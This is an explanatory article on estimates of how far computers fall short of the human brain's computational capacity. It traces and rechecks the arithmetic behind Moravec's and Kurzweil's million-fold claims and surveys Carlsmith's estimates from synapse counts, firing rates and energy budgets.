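# How much simpler are computers than the human brain? Estimates of the gap and the million-fold claim

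## What a comparison of brains and computers measures

The human brain and the digital computer both process information, and for half a century researchers and forecasters have tried to estimate the gap between them. The best-known estimate is a factor of a million. The roboticist Hans Moravec arrived at it in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (1976), an essay on why artificial intelligence had made disappointing progress. Around 1999 the inventor Ray Kurzweil restated it more memorably, saying that computers were "a million times simpler" than the brain. Both men used such figures to forecast when machines would catch up.

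The million-fold claim is hard to check as stated. "Simpler" could refer to speed, number of parts, memory or design, and a machine can be worse than the brain on one of these and better on another. "Computers" is also ambiguous, since machines called computers differ from each other by much more than a factor of a million. An estimate therefore needs a figure for the brain, a figure for a particular machine, and a reason to think that both figures count the same sort of thing, which is the hardest of the three to provide.

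### Neurons, synapses and spikes

Estimates for the brain usually start from its roughly 100 billion nerve cells, or neurons. This account follows *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a long study by Joseph Carlsmith for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts for it.

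A typical neuron receives signals on branching extensions called dendrites and sends them out along a single long fibre, the axon. Pumps in the cell's membrane keep the concentrations of sodium, potassium and other ions different inside and outside the cell, which creates a voltage across the membrane. Incoming signals raise or lower that voltage. If it reaches a threshold, channels in the membrane open, ions flow in, and a brief electrical pulse, or spike, travels down the axon to its far ends. There the axon meets other neurons at junctions called synapses. An arriving spike can release chemicals called neurotransmitters, which cross a narrow gap and change the voltage of the receiving cell.

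A neuron's firing rate is the average number of spikes it sends per second, and a synaptic event is the arrival of one spike at one synapse. Multiplying the number of synapses in the brain by the average firing rate gives a rough count of its synaptic events per second. Modellers often represent the expected effect of an event with one number, the synaptic weight. Weights change with experience, which is one way a brain learns.

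This textbook picture leaves out a good deal. Some neurons pass current to each other directly, some chemicals drift through the tissue and affect whole groups of cells, and the brain's non-neuronal cells may do more than support neurons. Much of the dispute over the brain's figure is about whether an estimate has to include any of this.

### Operations, instructions and powers of ten

The usual measure of a computer's arithmetic speed is FLOP/s, floating point operations per second. A floating point operation is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers stored in a form like scientific notation. Older estimates use MIPS, millions of instructions per second. An instruction may be an addition, a comparison or a movement of data, so there is no fixed conversion between MIPS and FLOP/s.

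Neither measure covers everything a computer needs. Carlsmith's estimates assume enough memory and fast enough connections to keep the arithmetic units busy, which is often not the case in real brain simulations. The neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich, for instance, reported that one simulation would have needed 10,000 terabytes to store its synaptic weights. He didn't have that much memory, so he had the program regenerate the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step.

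The quantities involved are so large that people compare them by orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. A page from the Foresight Institute, a technology non-profit, rates machines by the exponent of ten in their operations per second. The 1940s computer ENIAC scores 3.7, a classic Macintosh 5.5, the chess machine Deep Blue 12.5 (for chess only), and a person working with pencil and paper about minus two. A million-fold difference is six points on this scale.

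### The capacity gap

Let B be the brain's estimated operations per second and M the operations per second of a stated machine. The capacity gap is then

G = B / M

and its size in orders of magnitude is log₁₀ B − log₁₀ M. A gap below 1 means that the machine is faster than the estimate for the brain.

Round numbers, chosen for convenience, show how the formula behaves. If the brain has 10¹¹ neurons with 1,000 synapses each, and every neuron fires once per second, there are 10¹⁴ synaptic events per second. If one machine operation can stand in for one event, B is 10¹⁴. For a computer that performs 10⁸ operations per second, G = 10¹⁴ / 10⁸ = 10⁶, which is the well-known million-fold gap. For the V100, a graphics processor that cost about $10,000 in 2020 and performs around 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, G is about 1, so there is essentially no gap.

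If the firing rate is raised to ten spikes per second and each event is allowed 100 operations, B becomes 10¹⁷ and the V100 falls short by a factor of a thousand. Only the assumptions have changed, and researchers have seriously proposed both values. Neuroscientists can try to measure the firing rate, but the number of operations per event is a judgement about how much of the biology a computer would have to reproduce. Without that judgement, B can't be expressed in the same units as a computer's speed.

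### Other things "complexity" can mean

G compares operations per second. A person who calls a computer "simpler" than a brain may instead mean that it has fewer parts, stores less information, or could be specified by a shorter set of instructions (its description length). Carlsmith's figures for the V100 show that such measures can give very different results for a single chip.

| Measure | V100 | Human brain | Which is ahead |
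|---|---|---|---|
| Parts, counting neurons | 2×10¹⁰ transistors | about 10¹¹ neurons | Brain, 5 times |
| Parts, counting synapses | 2×10¹⁰ transistors | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses | Brain, 5,000 to 50,000 times |
| Memory, at one byte per synapse | 3×10¹⁰ bytes | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ bytes | Brain, roughly 3,000 to 30,000 times |
| Short-distance communication | 10¹² bytes per second | 10¹¹ bytes per second | V100, 10 times |
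| Long-distance communication | 3×10¹¹ bytes per second | 10⁹ bytes per second | V100, 300 times |

The brain's communication figures are rough guesses by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, which Carlsmith did not vet. The memory row is based on the assumption that the brain stores knowledge mainly in its synaptic weights. Even if some rows are off by a factor of ten, no single ratio would sum up the table.

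The physicist Murray Gell-Mann and Seth Lloyd, a professor of mechanical engineering, thought that capturing every notion of complexity would take many different quantities. They considered "effective complexity", the length of a highly compressed description of a thing's regularities, closest to ordinary usage. In an interview for Web of Stories, Gell-Mann compared this with logical depth, Charles Bennett's measure of how long a short program must run before it prints out a description of the thing. An observer can easily confuse the two. Something may look complicated because its description is long, or because a very short description takes an enormous amount of computing to unfold. The digits of pi look complicated for the second reason. The brain may too, in part, since the genome is far too small to specify its synapses one by one.

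Moravec wanted a measure that would not depend on how a system works inside, so he tried measuring predictability. On this view, a stationary rock computes very little because anyone can predict what it will do next. If a machine can move to any of N equally likely states in time t, its "compute power" is log₂(N)/t bits per second, so a perfectly predictable machine scores zero. Moravec saw that the score depends on the observer. For example, a display that counts 1, 2, 3, 4 is predictable to an adult but may be informative to a small child.

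Some people accept that brains are more complex than computers but deny that counting is the way to show it. Deacon and Koutroufinis (2012), in *Information, complexity, and dynamic depth*, locate the difference in how a system's processes cause and constrain one another at several levels, and explicitly not in numbers of elements or operations per second. If they are right, the million-fold figure could be an accurate value of G and still not measure what makes brains complex. Rolf Landauer, a physicist of computation, called most measures of complexity "conspicuously vacuous", as quoted in Cosma Shalizi's lecture slides, *Quantitative Complexity Measures* (2010).

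### Four meanings of "equivalent to the brain"

Restricting the comparison to operations per second does not settle what B stands for. Carlsmith explains the difficulty with an analogy in which someone needs to know how many bricks to buy for a bridge, but the only existing bridge is steel. With some effort, they could work out how many bricks do the job of a given amount of steel and conclude that 100,000 would be enough. But they couldn't say how many bricks the steel bridge is *equivalent* to until somebody explained what they wanted to know. People talk about "the FLOP/s equivalent to the brain" fairly often but rarely define it, and Carlsmith found four things they might mean.

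One measure considers only task performance. It is the fewest FLOP/s with which any program could turn the brain's inputs into outputs as good as the brain's. This minimum is very hard to estimate because it depends on how efficient the best possible program would be, and a single working example is poor evidence about that.

Another is brain-like performance, which requires the program to resemble the brain internally as well. It is hard to decide how much resemblance to require. A program might copy the division of labour between the two hemispheres but work in a completely different, far more efficient way within each. It is unclear whether that would be enough and, if not, where to draw the line. Carlsmith points out that the same problem arises for a chip that engineers understand completely. The 6502, an early microprocessor, can run the video game Donkey Kong. To play the game "the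 way the 6502 does", a program might have to imitate every transistor, only the logic gates, or only the overall architecture. All three are correct descriptions of the chip, but imitating it at each level takes very different amounts of computation.

A forecaster may care more about findability, meaning the FLOP/s used by a system that people could actually discover or train. Carlsmith's preferred version is the FLOP/s of the first human-built systems that do the brain's tasks. This bears directly on when such systems will arrive, but estimating it requires knowing which kinds of training produce which abilities, which is most of the original problem.

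The remaining option is to treat the brain as a computer and ask how many operations it performs. But "operation" has no general meaning. The brain opens and closes ion channels far more often than it passes spikes through synapses, so the answer depends on which of these one chooses to count. Carlsmith finds it more promising to ask about the most demanding task an arbitrarily skilled programmer could get a brain to do, although it is unclear where programming a brain would end and rebuilding it would begin.

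Carlsmith also offers a test for any of these definitions, which is whether it gives the correct speed when applied to a computer. Counting low-level parts fails this test. The V100 has about 2×10¹⁰ transistors and runs at about 10⁹ cycles per second, so counting one operation per transistor per cycle gives 2×10¹⁹ FLOP/s, some 200,000 times the chip's actual speed. Programmers have also simulated the 6502 chip transistor by transistor. The original ran at about a million cycles per second, while the simulation ran at about a thousand on a computer running at about a billion. Carlsmith puts this slow-down at a factor of about a million. Estimating the 6502's capacity from the computation needed to simulate it this way would therefore give a figure about a million times too high.

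This shows that an estimator can add six orders of magnitude to an estimate just by choosing the wrong level of detail. It doesn't show that estimates for the brain are too high by nearly that much, since nobody knows which parts of a brain correspond to transistors. Carlsmith thinks it is not entirely clear which concept Moravec and Kurzweil had in mind in their original claims, though there is some support for task performance alone.

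### Enough and required

A single workable design can show that 100,000 bricks are enough for a building, but showing that 100,000 are *required* would mean ruling out every design that uses fewer, including those no engineer has thought of. Estimates that start from the brain almost always show, at most, that a given amount of computing power is enough. Carlsmith's headline estimate, for example, is that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain's task performance, given the right software.

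If B is a sufficient budget, a machine that reaches it has the arithmetic speed for the job. A machine that falls short of B may still be fast enough, since a better program might manage with less. A million-fold gap G is therefore an upper limit on the shortfall, and the true shortfall could be much smaller or zero. Christiano told Carlsmith that, for at least some tasks, he expected the brain to use most of its resources in a nearly optimal way, which is a reason to think the true shortfall may sometimes be close to the limit. Carlsmith did not investigate the idea.

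"Enough" also means enough to *run* the right program once it exists. Producing that program takes additional computation. ResNet-152, an image classifier, needs about 10¹⁰ operations to label one picture and took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times more. Kurzweil allowed for something like this in MIT Technology Review's *The Story of the 21st Century* (2000), calling computational power a necessary but not sufficient condition. Most objections have focused on "not sufficient" and asked where the software would come from. The claim that this much power is necessary is arguably bolder, because the brain's example can't establish it.

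*Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), by the computer scientist John McCarthy, had already disputed the need for a million-fold increase in processing power. McCarthy wrote that the computers of the day could achieve human-level intelligence if they were programmed well enough. He also saw no guarantee of success with the ideas then current in the field, even with a billion times the processing power. But he granted that the shortest path to artificial intelligence "may well include the million-fold increase". This is consistent with his other two claims, because more power could make artificial intelligence easier to discover without being necessary or guaranteeing success.

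## Where the million-fold figure came from

Moravec arrived at the million-fold figure through his work on computer vision. In the early 1970s, as a student of McCarthy's, he wrote simple programs for stereoscopic vision, which judges distance by comparing two views of a scene. He used a PDP-10, a Digital Equipment Corporation mainframe that performed about a million instructions per second. Moravec recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) that it was far too slow to run even these programs in real time, so matching a whole nervous system had to be even further out of reach. He first wrote up an estimate of the shortfall in 1974, and the essay of May 1976 contains two. One compares the PDP-10 with the human visual system, and the other compares how many different states a brain and a computer can reach in a given time.

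### The visual system against a PDP-10

The eye sends its signals to the brain through an optic nerve of about a million fibres, which Moravec treated as a picture of a million pixels. The retina, the sheet of nerve cells at the back of the eye, applies simple operations to this picture, such as detecting edges or motion. Moravec assumed that the visual cortex, the part of the brain that interprets the signals, computes as intensively as the retina does. He took the cortex to be 1,000 times as deep as the neurons that apply one simple operation, so each image would go through 1,000 operations. At ten images per second, the visual system performs

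1,000 × 10 = 10,000 operations per second, each on a whole million-pixel image.

For the computer, he chose one typical operation, which subtracts the average of the surrounding area from each pixel to bring out fine detail. A tightly hand-coded program on the PDP-10 needed at least ten seconds to do this to a picture of 256 by 256 pixels. A million-pixel picture is 16 times larger and would take 160 seconds, if it fitted in the machine at all. The computer's rate is therefore 1/160 of an operation per second, and the gap is

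10,000 ÷ (1/160) = 1,600,000.

Moravec then lowered the figure of 1.6 million, because a program may not need to apply every operation to every part of every picture, and a general-purpose computer can skip the unneeded ones. He allowed "an order of magnitude" for the saving and wrote down 100,000, although that is a reduction by a factor of 16.

The arithmetic is correct, but the result is proportional to the factor of 1,000, and Moravec offered no calculation for that factor. It is hard to defend as a literal ratio of thicknesses. The whole retina is half a millimetre thick, as Moravec noted in *After Life* (1989). If one simple operation takes up a tenth of that, tissue 1,000 times as deep would be five centimetres thick, while the cortex is a few millimetres thick. A factor of 50 to 100 would reduce the gap to roughly 100,000 before any discount. The estimate also covers only vision,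 and the 1976 essay does not scale it up to the rest of the brain.

### Neurons as switches

Moravec's other derivation uses his measure of compute power, log₂(N)/t. In one microsecond, a PDP-10 could carry out one of 2⁵ instructions on one of 2⁴ accumulators (fast stores for the numbers in use) and one of 2¹⁸ memory locations. This gives

log₂(2⁵ × 2⁴ × 2¹⁸) / 10⁻⁶ = 27 × 10⁶ bits per second.

That figure is too high because it counts every sequence of instructions as having a different outcome. Two unrelated additions, for example, leave the machine in the same state in either order. Moravec went to the opposite extreme and assumed that order never matters. The machine executes a million instructions per second, which can be ordered in 1,000,000! ways, and log₂(1,000,000!) is about 18.5 million. Subtracting this from 27 million leaves 8.5 million bits per second. Data from a disk would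 add less than a million, so he put the machine at 10⁷ bits per second at most.

For the brain he assumed 40 billion neurons, each either firing or not firing and able to change once per millisecond. He also assumed that evolution uses neurons fairly efficiently and that no important processing happens in chemical codes inside cells. If any combination of firing and silent neurons can follow any other, N is 2 to the power of 40 billion, and the brain's compute power is

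40 × 10⁹ bits / 10⁻³ s = 40 × 10¹² bits per second.

Moravec called this "about a million times the maximum power of the KA-10", the KA-10 being his model of PDP-10. His inputs give a higher ratio, 4 million for a machine figure of 10⁷ bits per second and 4.7 million for 8.5 million bits per second. Only the figure of 27 million bits per second, which he had already described as an extreme upper bound, gives a ratio close to "about a million", at 1.5 million.

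A factor of four hardly matters in a calculation this rough. Elsewhere in the same essay, Moravec put the number of neurons in animals of near-human intelligence at 100 billion, which would make the ratio 10 million. A neuron can supply one bit per millisecond only if it is equally likely to fire or stay silent in each millisecond. It would then fire about 500 times per second, far above realistic rates. On the other hand, the calculation leaves out a neuron's thousand or more synapses. These errors push the estimate in opposite directions, but there is no particular reason to expect them to cancel.

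The larger difficulty is that Moravec credited the brain with every possible way of wiring its neurons together but restricted the computer to its existing wiring. He acknowledged that this accounted for much of the difference. A PDP-10 had perhaps 100,000 components that could each switch in 100 nanoseconds. If engineers rewired them for each new task, the same hardware would have a potential compute power of 10¹² bits per second. He also listed how much of this power is lost when people use the computer in more convenient ways. Dividing his brain figure by each of these machine figures gives very different gaps.

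| How people use the PDP-10 | Bits per second | Gap to 40 × 10¹² |
|---|---|---|
| Components rewired for each task | 10¹² | 40 |
| Machine code, every sequence distinct | 27 × 10⁶ | 1.5 million |
| Machine code, Moravec's rounded maximum | 10⁷ | 4 million |
| Machine code, one user of a shared machine | 10⁶ | 40 million |
| Compiled high-level language, one user | 10⁵ | 400 million |
| Interpreted language, one user | 10⁴ | 4 billion |

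A single estimate for the brain and a single computer can therefore produce a gap of anywhere from 40 to 4 billion. Moravec chose a value in between because rewiring a machine takes far longer than programming it, and the design work was as much of an obstacle as the hardware. The million-fold figure thus partly reflects how engineers work, as well as the physical difference between a brain and a computer.

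### McCarthy's reply

In comments he wrote later that month, McCarthy doubted that a million-fold increase was necessary or sufficient. He also disputed Moravec's numbers. He thought that not having to apply every operation everywhere should reduce the computation by a factor of more than 16, and any reduction beyond that factor would shrink the gap in proportion.

McCarthy then used Moravec's own vision estimate to argue against him. If an image needs 1,000 operations at 160 seconds each, a PDP-10 can process it completely in 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours. McCarthy remarked that Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. On the KL-10, a faster PDP-10, the job would take 32,000 seconds, a little under nine hours. McCarthy's point was that anyone with a brute-force solution to vision should therefore have been able to demonstrate it on a single picture. He called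 "simply false" Moravec's claim that such solutions were known for most problems in artificial intelligence and that only the hardware made them impractical.

This seems right but incomplete. A machine a million times too slow for real-time vision could still show, over a weekend, that a vision program works. If nobody could do that, researchers lacked the programs as well as the speed.

It is less damaging to the idea that slow machines were holding up the search for those programs. *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (Moravec, 1978), a revised version of Moravec's essay, describes his own project, a vehicle meant to steer around obstacles using a television camera. The program needed several minutes to process each image, and he often couldn't tell whether a change had helped until it had processed tens of them, which took hours. Some of his more promising ideas would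 have slowed the program by another factor of 10 or 100, so each test would have taken days or weeks, and he couldn't reasonably try them. McCarthy's concession that the shortest path to artificial intelligence might include the million-fold increase is consistent with this. The two men disagreed more about what the field should work on next. As Moravec remembered it, McCarthy wanted theoretical breakthroughs, and jokingly put the number needed at "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins".

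### The figure in Moravec's later texts

In the 1978 version, Moravec put the shortfall at "a hundred thousand to a million times" for the things that humans are specially wired to do, such as seeing. He also wrote that he had derived the factor of one million in two different ways, though the calculations were unchanged. One gives 1.6 million or 100,000 for vision alone, and the other gives 4 million for the whole brain.

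In the revision, Moravec called the KA a medium-sized computer, though it had been a large one when it was new and sold for about half a million dollars. The biggest scientific computers, which sold for around 10 million dollars, were about 100 times as fast. Measured against one of those, the gap shrinks from his rounded figure of a million to 10,000, or to 40,000 using his actual inputs. In 1976 Moravec had also estimated that $1,000 would buy a microcomputer somewhat less powerful than the KA. A laboratory with a million dollars could buy a thousand of them and, if it could get them to work together, reduce the gap to a factor of roughly a thousand.

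Moravec also wrote a popular version, which carries a 1978 copyright and appeared in print in 1982. In it, Moravec (1978), in *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine*, offered the plainest statement of the claim. A typical computer is a million times less powerful than a brain, he wrote, because it performs a million simple steps per second while the brain's 40 billion neurons can each switch a thousand times. Those numbers do not give a million:

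(40 × 10⁹ × 1,000) ÷ 10⁶ = 40 million.

The discrepancy has two sources. In his technical calculation, Moravec counted one PDP-10 instruction as about ten bits and one change in a neuron as one bit, and got a ratio of 4 million. In the popular sentence, he treats a computer step and a neuron's switch as equal, which makes the ratio ten times larger. The remaining factor of four comes from the old rounding. In 2004 Moravec recalled first estimating about a trillion operations per second for the brain, against a million for the computers of the time. Those figures do give a ratio of a million, but a trillion is only a fortieth of the switching rate in the essays.

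The vision estimate in the same text also contains an arithmetic error. Moravec again put the visual cortex at 10,000 operations per second, but he converted this to "3 million an hour" instead of 36 million. Since the computer managed 30 per hour, his number gives a gap of 100,000, and the correct one gives 1.2 million. He may have applied the discount from 1976 without mentioning it. He then argued that the two methods agreed because the visual cortex makes up about ten percent of the brain, so a gap of 100,000 for vision becomes a million for the whole brain. With the corrected hourly rate, the same step gives 12 million. That is three times the 4 million from counting states, so the two methods still roughly agree, but both give well over a million.

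Moravec also qualified the claim by noting that the PDP-10 design was by then a decade old and that machines at a similar price had become ten times as fast. He proposed that 10,000 of the fastest scientific computers, costing a hundred billion dollars in total, should be as intelligent as a human if they ran the right program. He had estimated that rewiring a PDP-10 would gain a factor of about 100,000, but he lowered this to about 1,000. That would leave a 4,000-fold gap, compared with a 40-fold gap under the 1976 figures.

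By the late 1980s Moravec had dropped both derivations. He scaled up from the retina instead, and put the whole brain at 10 trillion computer instructions per second. In *After Life*, he wrote that this was 10,000 times the power of a Cray 2, then the fastest commercial supercomputer, and "about one million times the power of a typical desk computer". The Cray comparison is consistent with his figure of a billion instructions per second for that machine. The other comparison implies a desk computer of 10 MIPS, ten times the speed of the PDP-10. But the power available to individual AI programs stayed at about 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990, according to *AI's Sudden Boil*, an account of computing in AI and robotics research. Moravec's estimate for the brain was 10 million times that.

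### Kurzweil's million

In *Discussion between Ray Kurzweil and Kip Crosby, moderated by Mike Malone* (Malone, 1999), Malone first asked how powerful computers had become. Kurzweil replied that they were "still a million times simpler than the human brain" but could already imitate some of its processes. Shortly afterwards he said that growth in computing would remove a "millionfold disparity" by 2020, but that organising those computing resources into something intelligent would take longer. Here, at least, he was evidently talking about processing capacity.

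Later in the same conversation he supplied the brain's half of the ratio. He counted 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each, and every connection performing 200 calculations per second:

10¹¹ × 10³ × 200 = 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second.

He called this 20 million billion calculations per second, or 20 billion MIPS, and both conversions are right. A computer would have to run at 20,000 MIPS for the gap to be a million-fold. Personal computers were far slower than that. *AI's Sudden Boil* gives 1,000 MIPS for the machines that AI and robotics researchers were using in 2000, which makes the gap 20 million-fold.

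Kurzweil's own data lead to a similar answer. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, fitted a formula to the calculations per second that $1,000 had bought over the twentieth century:

10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

The formula gives about 1.4 × 10⁹ for 1999, a 14-million-fold gap, and 2.5 × 10⁹ for 2000, an 8-million-fold gap. By the same formula, the gap for a $1,000 computer falls to a million-fold in about 2003.

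Some of Kurzweil's other estimates would narrow the gap, but to well below a million. He thought that the simple calculations in an artificial neural network would cost at least 100 times less than those of an ordinary processor, which would reduce the 1999 gap to 140,000 or less. He also regarded his figure for the brain as "conservatively high". In a November 2000 talk, *The 21st Century*, Kurzweil (2001) reported that a detailed model of part of the human auditory system needed 100 to 1,000 times less computation than the theoretical capacity of the neurons it replaced. If the whole brain could be simplified to the same extent, the gap to a 1999 personal computer would be between 14,000 and 140,000. A million lies between these reduced gaps and the original one, so it is a defensible round number for Kurzweil's views as a whole, but it isn't the quotient of the figures he usually gave.

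His wording also varied. In the November 2000 talk, he said the machines "we interact with" were on the order of a million times simpler than "the human brain and body". He gave no processing rate for the body, so this can't be the same ratio. He was explaining why people think of machines as brittle and unemotional, so "simpler" may refer to design more than speed.

In *An interview with Ray Kurzweil* (Michaels, 2000), from the same month, Kurzweil this time applied the million to "our most complex machines". If he meant the fastest ones, the figure is much too large. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, Moravec (1998) put the best experimental supercomputers at a few million MIPS, only several thousand times less than Kurzweil's 20 billion for the brain. IBM was also building Blue Gene, which Kurzweil expected to reach a twentieth of the brain's capacity.

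Kurzweil used a million for several other comparisons. In the talk, he estimated that all human brains together outperformed all the world's computers by a factor of more than a million. He put the brains at 10²⁶ calculations per second, so if the factor were exactly a million, the computers would have totalled 10²⁰. That would take a hundred billion machines of 1,000 MIPS, more than ten for every person alive, so the true factor must have been far larger than a million. In both the talk and the interview with Malone, he also predicted that a one-inch cube of carbon nanotube circuitry would be about a million times *more* powerful than the brain. The repetition makes it look as if he used the figure to mean "enormously", though he did have calculations behind some of these claims.

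### One ratio, several machines

For each text, dividing the author's figure for the brain's speed by a million gives the computer speed that would make the claim exact.

| Text | Brain, per second | Speed needed for a million-fold gap | Machine and its speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1976 | 4 × 10¹³ bits | 4 × 10⁷ bits per second | PDP-10, about 10⁷ bits per second |
| Moravec, copyright 1978 | 4 × 10¹³ switches | 40 MIPS | "Typical" computer, 1 MIPS |
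| Moravec, 1989 | 10¹³ instructions | 10 MIPS | Desk computer, speed not given |
| Malone's interview with Kurzweil, 1999 | 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations | 20,000 MIPS | Personal computer, about 1,000 MIPS |

The speed required in 1999 is 2,000 times the speed required in 1989, although both men described the gap with the same number. Computers improved greatly over the period, so a fixed estimate for the brain would have produced a rapidly shrinking ratio. But the estimates for the brain were growing too. Between the popular essay and the 1999 interview, the number of neurons rose from 40 billion to 100 billion, and Kurzweil multiplied by 1,000 connections per neuron, which Moravec had not counted. He allowed 200 events per second in place of 1,000. Together these changes make the brain 500 times as powerful:

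2.5 × 1,000 × 0.2 = 500.

Over roughly the same years, the computers available to AI researchers went from 1 MIPS to 1,000 MIPS. The ratio therefore fell only from 40 million to 20 million, and both figures could be very loosely rounded to a million. Moravec's old count of 4 × 10¹³ would have given a ratio of 40,000 for a computer in 2000. Someone who heard "a million" in the 1970s and again in 1999 could easily have concluded that two decades of faster hardware had not narrowed the gap.

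The million-fold figure was also used to compare computers with other computers. In *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), a much-discussed warning about new technologies, the computer scientist Bill Joy expected that by 2030 people could build machines "a million times as powerful as the personal computers of today" (quoted by the website Manifest-Tech). Taking 1,000 MIPS for a personal computer of the time, that is 10¹⁵ operations per second, a twentieth of Kurzweil's estimate for the brain but ten times the 10¹⁴ that Moravec had arrived at by 1998.

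Kurzweil himself was soon quoting a much smaller gap. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*, puts the brain at 10¹⁶ calculations per second, half his earlier figure. In an interview for Forbes' *Long Live AI* (2005), he compared the same number with IBM's Blue Gene/L, which had reached 100 trillion calculations per second and so was short by a factor of 100. His earlier figure implies a gap of 20 million for a personal computer in 2000, which is 200,000 times larger. A factor of two of that difference came from the smaller estimate for the brain, and the other 100,000 came from replacing the personal computer with a 2005 supercomputer.

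## Estimating the brain's capacity by counting signals between neurons

Kurzweil got his figure for the brain by multiplying its connections by a number of calculations per second for each one. Most people who have tried to estimate the brain's capacity have done much the same with different numbers. In general form, the method is

B = S × f × c

where S is the number of synapses, f is the average firing rate, and c is the number of operations a computer needs to reproduce one synaptic event.

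*Brain performance in FLOPS*, a survey by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, lists estimates from 10¹² to 10²⁸ FLOP/s across all methods. The group doubted some of these estimates. Those that simply count synaptic events mostly fall between 10¹² and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

### Neurons and synapses

Estimators usually get S by multiplying the number of neurons by the number of synapses per neuron. For many years the standard figure was 100 billion neurons, but the mathematician Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, found no clear study behind it. Earlier estimates had ranged from 3 billion in 1895 to a trillion in 1981, and researchers settled on 100 billion around 1991.

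Azevedo and colleagues replaced it with a measurement in 2009. They broke brain tissue down into a suspension of cell nuclei, stained the nuclei for a protein found in neurons, and counted samples. The brains of four men aged 50 to 71 had 86.1 billion neurons on average, with a standard deviation of 8.1 billion. Goriely pointed out that four brains say rather little about the average for everyone. The 95% confidence interval is

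86.1 ± 3.18 × 8.1/√4 = 86.1 ± 12.9 billion,

or 73 to 99 billion. A second group used the same technique on five women aged 71 to 84 and found an average of 67.3 billion, with an interval of 61 to 73 billion. The two intervals barely touch. Goriely considered age, sex, brain weight and laboratory error, and couldn't settle on an explanation.

*Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* used a different technique, counting cells in sampled sections under a microscope, on four Danish brains. It judged the 2009 result to be within the normal range once the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain, is left out. The dispute hardly matters for B anyway, because going from 61 to 99 billion neurons multiplies the answer by only 1.6.

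The location of the neurons matters more. *The uniqueness of the human brain* puts only 16 billion of the 86 billion in the cerebral cortex. Most of the others are in the cerebellum, which has about a tenth of the brain's mass. Anyone who multiplies all 86 billion by the number of synapses per neuron typical of the cortex assumes that neurons in the cerebellum have just as many.

Synapses are harder to count than neurons. They measure 200 to 500 nanometres across, so they are visible only under an electron microscope, and they begin to decay soon after death. Most of the estimates Carlsmith found are of 1,000 to 10,000 synapses per neuron on average, and 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ in the whole brain.

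Even the multiplication is open to dispute. *On human nanoscale synaptome* multiplies the number of neurons by the number of synapses per neuron, then halves the result because each synapse joins two neurons and could be counted twice. This is correct if the number per neuron includes both incoming and outgoing synapses. If it includes only one kind, halving makes the total too low by a factor of two.

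The number of synapses can also be estimated from their density, without counting neurons. *Volume electron microscopy reveals unique laminar synaptic characteristics* reports 0.41 synapses per cubic micrometre in part of the human entorhinal cortex, a region involved in memory, and cites 0.49 for another area of cortex. *Multi-scale spiking network model of human cerebral cortex* uses a value equivalent to 0.66. The human cortex has a volume of roughly half a litre, or 5 × 10¹⁴ cubic micrometres, so these densities imply 2 × 10¹⁴ to 3.3 × 10¹⁴ synapses. The cerebellum would add some more. This makes the lower half of the usual range look more likely, although a few small samples are weak evidence for a total.

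### Firing rates and the energy budget

Some neurons in slices of human cortex have fired more than 300 spikes per second, but most recordings in living animals show rates between 0.01 and 10. Even these rates may overstate the average, because electrodes detect busy neurons more easily than ones that rarely fire. By one estimate, more than 90% of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex may be nearly silent.

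Energy use provides a check on firing rates that doesn't depend on which cells an electrode finds. A neuron uses energy to restore its ion balance after each spike, so its energy supply limits how often it can spike. In *The Cost of Cortical Computation* (2003), Peter Lennie used this reasoning to estimate that neurons in the cortex average 0.16 spikes per second. When he chose assumptions that all tended to underestimate the energy each spike uses, the estimate rose only to 0.94. He calculated that an average of 1.8 would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses, and 13 would take more than the whole body uses.

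Carlsmith gave most weight to these energy estimates and adopted a range of 0.1 to 1 spike per second. AI Impacts had estimated 0.1 to 2, while the experts Carlsmith consulted tended to use 1 to 10. Lennie's figure is for the cortex, and some cells elsewhere, such as the large Purkinje cells of the cerebellum, are much more active. Carlsmith thought the average could be near 10, but that would require Lennie's estimate to be off by a factor of 10 to 100.

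The brain's energy budget may also rule out some combinations of S and f. A neuron with more synapses uses more energy on transmission each time it fires, so a brain with 10¹⁵ synapses may not be able to sustain as high a firing rate as one with 10¹⁴. Multiplying the highest plausible S by the highest plausible f could therefore give a signaling rate that requires more energy than the brain receives.

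### Operations per synaptic event

The simplest value for c is one. When a spike arrives, the program adds the synaptic weight to the receiving neuron's voltage, which takes one addition. Artificial neural networks typically multiply an input by a weight before adding it, which takes two operations. But people often compare such an input to a firing rate, which summarises several spikes, so the number of operations per spike could still be below two.

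These operations needn't be very precise. One study found that a synapse stores at least 4.7 bits, and another source puts the resolution of a neuron's voltage at six or seven bits. Carlsmith guessed that 8-bit arithmetic would be adequate, whereas a standard floating point operation uses 32 bits.

A real synapse does more than add a number. Its effect on the receiving cell rises and fades over milliseconds, and the exact shape of this rise and fall can determine whether two inputs combine to trigger a spike. In 2010, Rahul Sarpeshkar, an engineer who designs circuits inspired by biology, allowed 40 operations for this. Synapses are also unreliable and sometimes release no neurotransmitter when a spike arrives. A computer can probably imitate that using random numbers, which take little computation, although the neuroscientist Erik De Schutter told Carlsmith it was an open question whether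 the brain controls the randomness in some more complicated way. Carlsmith used 100 operations as his high value, which covers Sarpeshkar's 40 and leaves a margin for anything else he had missed.

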